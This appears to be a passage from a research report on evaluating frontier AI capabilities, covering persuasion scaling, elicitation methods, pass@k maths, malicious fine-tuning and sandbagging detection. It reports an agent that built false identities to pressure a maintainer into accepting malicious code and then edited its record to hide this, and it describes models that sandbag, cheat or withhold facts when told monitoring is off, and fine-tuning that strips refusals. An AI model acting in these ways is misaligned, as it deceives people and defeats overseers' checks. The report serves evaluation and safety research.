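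In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

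Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

One failed attempt is weak evidence about ability, because another maintainer might have given in. AISI also thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The incident is stronger evidence about propensity, since the agent chose to manipulate someone to reach a technical goal. It also shows that tests of political persuasion leave out skills such as choosing a target, maintaining several identities and changing tactics after a setback. Evaluators could test these skills in a simulated software project, with paid participants who have agreed in advance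 that someone may try to deceive them.

### Can developers predict persuasion from scale?

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the most direct evidence. Its models covered more than four orders of magnitude in training compute. Across all of them, the effect grew with compute $C$ roughly as

$$E(C) = E(C_0) + 1.59 \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0},$$

so ten times the compute added 1.59 points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models to which the researchers had given identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points, with a narrow interval from 1.42 to 2.25. A developer could use such a trend to forecast how persuasive a larger model would be after the same simple post-training.

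The trend is much less useful for models that had received their companies' own post-training. Their estimated gain was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to rule out a real trend, but post-training clearly made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they probably used the same pretraining compute. A developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from scale, according to the formula. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be considerably larger.

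Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 to 9 points. It became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which has roughly 50 times its estimated compute. The same method helped the companies' own models by only 0.6 points on average. A forecast for a small model could therefore be badly wrong if the forecaster ignores improvements that outsiders could make.

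Counting a model's checkable claims may be a cheaper way to forecast how persuasive it is, because a developer can do it automatically, without recruiting participants. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 study, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But 13 groups is a small sample, and a model trained to produce more claims might pad its replies with unconvincing ones.

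These studies measured average changes in political attitudes. None measured how success at deception or at sustained manipulation of a chosen target changes with compute, so a developer has no trend from which to predict those abilities before training.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn different conclusions about whether to set a danger level for manipulation. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, introduced in late 2023, tracked persuasion, but the April version of *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures including its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for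 political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to test for before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a biological or chemical attack.

Google DeepMind took the opposite course that September. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical capability level for models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. They said the new level built on the company's research into how AI manipulates people, and the company told Axios it had developed new evaluations with human participants.

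The two positions have since moved somewhat closer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets severity levels for hacking and biological weapons but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often suits the problem better than testing before it. Google DeepMind (2026) also described its critical level for manipulation as exploratory. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept that level and added lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

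The main disagreement is about what tests before release can achieve. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models beat every group of human persuaders by several points, which weakens the claim that persuasion cannot be measured. But the experiments do not show at what score severe harm becomes likely, and Google's definition gives no number either. OpenAI's case for monitoring is reasonable for influence operations run through its own products, where it can see and close the accounts. Monitoring does not help against a stolen model or a small open model that somebody has trained to persuade, and it would have to work in real time to stop an agent like the one in AISI's test.

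## Drawing out ability with prompts, tools and more computation

An evaluator can often raise a model's score on any of these tests without changing the model, by improving the prompt, adding tools, or letting it work longer or try again. But an evaluator who fixes every mistake by hand is measuring their own ability instead of the model's.

### METR's elicitation procedure

In 2024 METR published guidelines for this problem, which are still among the clearest public statements of method. They aim to measure what someone could get out of a model with moderate extra effort, without the evaluator having to make all of that effort. The users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any evaluator could. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator tries to draw out the ability.

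The evaluator needs one set of tasks for improving the agent (the development set) and another kept aside for the final score (the test set). Before looking at failures, they make sure the model has had at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The scaffold must let the model reason in writing, run commands and manage tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take into account at once). If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the strongest.

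The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do during the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to capability, and one small fix works for nearly all tasks | A bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Repair it and rerun, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it |
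| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause problems in others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set |

Refusals on ethical grounds count as spurious failures, because a little further training would probably remove them. The evaluator should also try seriously to fix real failures, but only on the development set. The evaluator can move on to the test set after fixing all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, fixing the five most important ones is enough.

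METR suggests separating spurious failures from real ones by asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. If a model always assumes tasks are easy, a line in the prompt might correct it, but if it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, its poor judgement is a real limitation.

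These decisions leave room for cheating, and METR's rules mainly guard against evaluators who want a low score. Evaluators can count a spurious failure as a success, but they need specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, to discard a success as memorised. If excluding or repeating runs makes the score significantly lower, METR treats this as evidence of manipulation. Other warning signs are a low success rate on easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which may mean that the evaluator overfitted the agent to the development tasks. Results that vary wildly on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 points out of 10, also need an explanation.

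Finally, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible result and write down why. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. They do not have to prove that no such improvement exists. METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that works, and would ideally have another team try.

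METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way, and no experiment had confirmed that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Which failures count as real rather than spurious also changes over time. One of METR's examples of a real failure was difficulty compressing the information needed for a long task to fit into the model's context. Evaluators now routinely use compaction, in which the model replaces earlier parts of its record with a summary, so agents can keep working for much longer.

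### How much prompts and tools add

METR also tried to measure the elicitation gap for GPT-4, using 195 tasks that included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded at 5 per cent of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded at 30 per cent. METR then added better prompts and tools. Its best agent generated eight possible actions at every step and chose the one scored highest by a second model, which was trained on 8,947 human ratings. This agent succeeded at 38 per cent, but the improvement over 30 per cent was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so a more elaborate scaffold can lower the score.

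METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to draw out much more ability from a model that has already been competently trained as an agent. But it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so that model's 5 per cent score was probably too low and the estimated gain from post-training too high. METR might also have underestimated the gain from better agents, because it did not have full access to the model's weights and left out many obvious techniques. Its tasks also had little to do with dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to bring out.

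Some agents from 2026 have a larger gap. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would lead another model to produce poems that a hidden judge scored highly. It could learn what scored well only by submitting poems to the judge, and the number of submissions was limited. Better prompts and scaffolds roughly doubled its final result, whatever the limit.

The researchers divided performance into efficiency (how much the agent improved with each score it used) and propensity (how much of its allowance of scores it used before stopping). As the allowance grew, the agent used a smaller share of it. Telling it to keep working did not solve this. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent claimed it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the allowance left on average. When the researchers made it use 95 per cent of its scores before the final evaluation, it wasted many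 of them on large, uninformative batches. They got better results by starting a fresh agent each time one tried to finish, and giving it the old agent's files and a summary.

Telling models in the prompt that the judge's taste was learnable and that nearly perfect scores were possible raised their efficiency. For GPT-5.5, this information alone raised the result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale. An attacker might lack this information, since someone probing a real system does not know whether it has a weakness. The experiment used only one artificial kind of task, so the doubling may not carry over to hacking or anything else. But under METR's rules, giving up with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure that evaluators should fix, and a simple instruction was not enough to fix it here.

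### Many attempts at the same task

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. An evaluator can spend it on one long attempt or on many separate ones. Separate attempts follow the same formula as phishing emails sent to several people: if a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

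$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2 per cent success rate therefore has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeating them helps only if somebody can recognise a success. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit works, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may have no idea which two are right.

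The formula applies to a single task, so it goes wrong if an evaluator uses the average success rate for a whole test. Suppose a model averages 2 per cent on a test of 100 tasks. It might succeed 2 per cent of the time on every task, or 20 per cent of the time on ten tasks and never on the rest, or always on two tasks and never on the rest. With 100 attempts at each task, we would expect it to solve 87, 10 or 2 tasks respectively. Using the average in the formula gives 87, the highest of these, because it treats all tasks as equally hard.

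Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined real data on mathematics problems and on prompts meant to get past models' refusals. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. But the average of this chance across all of them usually fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard cases remained unsolved even after many attempts.

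A short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows where the power law comes from. Let $\mathcal{P}(p)$ describe how common tasks with success probability $p$ are, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. After many attempts, nearly all the unsolved tasks are ones with a very small $p$, for which $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$. The unsolved share is then

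$$1 - \text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,\mathcal{P}(p)\,dp \;\approx\; c\int_0^\infty e^{-pk}\,p^{\alpha-1}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$, the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

Forecasting the result of many attempts therefore depends on the hardest tasks, and a few attempts give the least information about those. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the pass rate and the number of attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this often predicted pass rates above 100 per cent. One reason is that the points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent.

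Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how success probabilities vary between tasks, using a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), and made more attempts at the hardest tasks. With a total of 10,000 attempts across 100 to 200 problems, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts at each problem much more accurately than earlier methods did. Their method assumes that every attempt at a task starts afresh with the same chance of success, so it does not cover an agent that learns from its failures. It is also impossible to tell from a few thousand failures whether a model would solve a task once in a million attempts or never.

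### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers face a similar problem with harmful answers. They may test a model on a thousand requests, but users will send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output, even if the model refused it nearly every time. They then extrapolated from the riskiest requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assumed a relationship that can be written as

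$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-c},$$

with $A$ and $c$ fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces the harmful output once in 100 million (10^8) tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4) tries. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will produce the output once in 100 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in ten. A test of 1,000 requests, each tried once, would almost certainly not have produced it at all.

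Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their set-ups for this kind of forecast, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. They underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method did so in 72 per cent. A smaller test checked full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for useful information. There, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of tries 75 per cent of the time.

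Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can warn a developer about a failure that never occurred in testing. Such forecasts are less useful against attackers who adapt to the model's answers, because the method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. The experiments also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

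### Longer attempts

METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, but recent agents can benefit from far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks. At the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so an attacker could do the same without being rich. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated networks by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the person running the agent.

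Results vary in other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
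| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the small usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

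Scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting 5 million tokens among ten separate attempts, instead of using them all on one, raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath the same change added only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse. Letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, so the scores overstate what a user gets if neither the user nor the model can pick out the right one.

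Token limits can also distort forecasts. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly as the time it takes a person, raised to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, AISI's 80 per cent time horizon for hacking was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because when AISI published its earlier trend, the longest task in its set took 12 hours.

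Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. This is a real case of the widening elicitation gap described at the start, and it made progress look slower in tests with the smaller budget.

### Choosing and reporting a budget

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an attempt with a low token limit costs $2 and succeeds 4 per cent of the time, which comes to $50 per success. With a medium limit, an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 25 per cent of the time, or $40 per success. With a high limit, it costs $18 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, or $60 per success. The medium limit would suit a criminal who wants many cheap break-ins. But testing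 only at that limit would understate what the model can do, and someone attacking a single valuable target might pay for the high limit. The right budget therefore depends on the attacker in the threat model.

If the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, they should raise the budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is still rising at the largest budget $B$ by

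$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points and $g$ is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They count anything below 1 point as weak growth. A model that scores 40 per cent with 25 million tokens and 43 per cent with 50 million has a $g$ of about 10, so its score is only a lower bound. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving by this measure at 50 million tokens.

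A flat curve can also mislead. When models got no feedback, at least 92 per cent of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Before concluding that more computation would not help, an evaluator should try ways to get the agent to use it, such as handing the work to a fresh agent.

Evaluators should report the whole curve of scores against tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and describe the number of attempts, the feedback and the rule for giving credit. They should also report any limits on time or the number of steps, since these can stop a run before it reaches the token limit. To estimate a trend, they need to test old and new models across the same wide range of budgets.

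A forecast for a planned model should likewise specify a budget and allow for tokens becoming cheaper by the time the model is in use. If the price falls to a fifth, an attacker who could afford 10 million tokens per attempt can now afford 50 million, a little over two doublings. On a test where each doubling adds 3 points, that attacker's success rate would rise by about 7 points even if the model were no better than its predecessor.

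## Drawing out ability by further training, including from models that underperform on purpose

Tests that use only prompts and tools cannot show everything that someone with a copy of the model's weights could do with it. An attacker who downloads or steals a model can also train it further, at a small fraction of the cost of building one. Evaluators therefore often fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further, before they test it.

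Fine-tuning removes refusals, which would otherwise hide ability. It teaches the model a task's format, such as how to call a particular tool or where to put the final answer, so it does not lose marks for mistakes unrelated to the ability being tested. It may also undo deliberate underperformance.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two questions that such training can answer. The first is what a person could make the model do. The evaluators stand in for that person, so their answer is reliable if they have at least as much skill and labour as the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably have more of both than a terrorist working alone. The second is whether the model could do better in real use than in the test, for example because it held back. This is harder to answer because the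 evaluators have to reproduce behaviour that the model may be hiding.

### Training on examples and training on rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators collect tasks with good solutions and train the model to reproduce the solutions. The training reduces the loss

$$\ell = -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$ for the task $x$. If the probability is one quarter, the loss is 2 bits, and if it rises to one half, the loss falls to 1 bit. This method needs demonstrations as good as the best work the model could do, and experts usually have to write them.

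In reinforcement learning, the model tries each task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This requires no demonstrations, but it does require a reliable way to score attempts, many tasks, and a model that already succeeds some of the time. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so training would usually have no success to reinforce. Evaluators can start with a few demonstrations to raise the success rate and then switch to rewards.

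### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

When a score jumps after fine-tuning, the model may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it. The amount of training needed helps distinguish the two. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only small numbers of randomly chosen parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). Training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the difference between the base model's score and its score after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95 per cent. Changing so few of a language model's billions of parameters leaves little room to store new skills, so most of the ability must already have been there.

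Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. They show the model one example at a time and record its loss on each answer before training on it. They then subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

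Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after $i-1$ examples, $\theta^*$ for the final weights and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end with 0.5 bits after 100 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after five examples, so its excess description length is $5 \times 1.5 = 7.5$ bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, which gives about 75 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after training, but the second had to learn about ten times as much.

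A single example can be enough if it shows the model which of its abilities to use. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". The model can already add, so it only needs an example to show which kind of answer the evaluator wants. If a task instead requires 50 facts the model doesn't know, and each example contains one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover every fact.

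The measure also counts the information needed to learn the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, and no fixed number of bits separates drawing out an ability from teaching one. But *Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and found that drawing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

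Whether further training unlocks an ability or teaches it affects who could obtain that ability for misuse. If a few examples are enough to unlock it, almost anyone with the weights can do so, whereas teaching it may require data that few people have. The distinction also affects forecasts. If evaluators taught the model a skill, its score partly reflects the quality of their data, so a trend in such scores will continue only if later evaluators have equally good data.

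### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it before the company released the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

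They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did not get worse at general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data. In early experiments, it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra training examples for that skill. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks and kept the professional-level ones for the test.

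The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained copy beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The trained copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level.

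In hacking, the gain on professional-level tasks was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better browsing, neither of which helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in its ordinary training.

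OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the trained copies did not reach the High level in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, including using training data closer to the protocol test and providing refusal rates before and after training. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which was to state clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

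Despite its name, the exercise did not find the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the pretraining data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models used for comparison, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The tests covered only one kind of attacker at one time. METR notes that the threat model excluded, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

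### Password-locked models

A model that holds back on purpose is harder to test. Researchers cannot easily check whether a method overcomes sandbagging in an ordinary model, because they do not know the true ability they are trying to recover. They therefore build password-locked models, which perform well only when the input contains a key and otherwise perform like a weaker model. The key reveals the true ability, and the researchers then see how much of it they can recover without the key:

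$$R = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{unlocked}} - S_{\text{locked}}},$$

where $S$ is the score in each condition. If a model scores 30 per cent when locked, 80 per cent with the key and 75 per cent after elicitation, then $R$ is 0.9.

According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these models in 2024 and found that fine-tuning reliably recovered the hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) then compared several methods and found that fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt, or writing the first words of the model's answer for it, worked moderately well. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, did not work. For models that hid an ability to write code, only fine-tuning worked.

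### The auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were locked. A real evaluator would not, and might wrongly conclude that a model was underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could identify such models, using two teams of researchers from UK AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless given a key. To win, the other team had to give both of these models at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging, and the other three at most 50 per cent.

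In phase one, the testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In phase two, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows the probabilities they gave.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
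| Baobab | Normal, with odd habits of wording | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The testers misjudged every model except Oak in phase one. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", though the rules gave them a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, while the normal models' odd habits looked suspicious. The testers were also misled because some prompts that should have made no difference raised the scores of normal models. A detector of deception in the models' internal activity pointed to Cedar, but the testers did not trust it enough.

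Training helped considerably. For each test, the testers took one correct solution written by a stronger model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the testers correctly identified it as underperforming on purpose. They also cleared Maple but became less suspicious of Oak, and they judged two of the five models correctly overall. They ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks or to train Yew at all. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking example after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

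But Oak's key raised its score by only 13 points. The single example evidently also taught it something, or drew out ability that the original model did not normally show. The same effect caused false positives. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab had not been holding back. On noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win or draw by copying the example.

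Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need the proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of the task being tested. Training on other tasks helped against Cedar's broad underperformance but did not help with Oak. Training the models not to refuse did not recover any hidden ability, so a copy without refusals, such as the one OpenAI made, could still be sandbagging.

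The game involved only one team of testers, both sandbagging models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Two studies from 2026 recovered hidden ability without changing the weights. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on the same questions when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. The difference gave them a direction $v$ in the space of possible activity. They then replaced the model's position along that direction with its honest value $t^*$:

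$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v,$$

where $h$ is the activity at one layer of the network. Everything unrelated to $v$ stays the same.

On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. (A value above 100 per cent means that the edited model scored slightly higher than the locked model did when given the password.) The method also explains why steering had failed. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the honest one, so a smaller push did not raise it.

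The method requires examples of the model answering honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers can be enough, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model may not have any, or may not know which answers are honest. Directions also did not transfer between models that underperformed because of a prompt and models that underperformed because of fine-tuning. The method failed on models protected by circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal activity whenever it starts to use the hidden ability.

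Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. When they told four models to answer wrongly, some heads became less coordinated with the others in their group. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered more of the lost performance than switching off random heads, and lowered accuracy when the models answered honestly by at most 1.25 percentage points.

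In both studies, the researchers prompted or trained the models to underperform. The results show that evaluators can reverse several known kinds of underperformance, but nobody has yet shown that a model that began to underperform on its own would have the same internal pattern.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, does not necessarily hold back. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models and found none that reliably behaved well only because it suspected a test. The models either behaved well out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested.

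The researchers therefore instructed some models to pursue a hidden goal only when nobody was watching. In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant and could withhold damaging facts from a customer. It recognised the test in every run. When a memo said monitoring was off, it withheld the facts in only 11 per cent of runs, often because it suspected the memo was part of the test. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on invented documents that made the memo more believable, and the rate rose to 90 per cent.

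They found the same effect in coding tests with DeepSeek V3.1. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers in which the model believed that monitoring was off from 48 to 84 per cent, and the share in which it cheated from 16 to 58 per cent. It never cheated when it doubted the claim that monitoring was off.

However, this kind of training can change more than a model's beliefs. In another set of coding tests, Kimi also cheated more when it knew that monitoring was on, and the rate rose from 3 to 32 per cent. The training also often damaged the models' reasoning in tests of this kind, so Haroen and colleagues had to add a training step to limit the damage. Scores on capability tests hardly changed, so an evaluator who checked only those could have missed the problem.

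These experiments measured propensities. Capability tests have the same problem if a model tries less hard when it recognises a test. But evaluators of capabilities do not need to convince the model that the situation is real, because they can train it to do as well as possible even when it knows it is being tested.

### When training gives an upper bound

Elicitation normally gives a lower bound on ability. According to Redwood Research, before treating a score after fine-tuning as an upper bound, a developer would have to show that a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, that the training penalises this underperformance, and that the penalty removes it.

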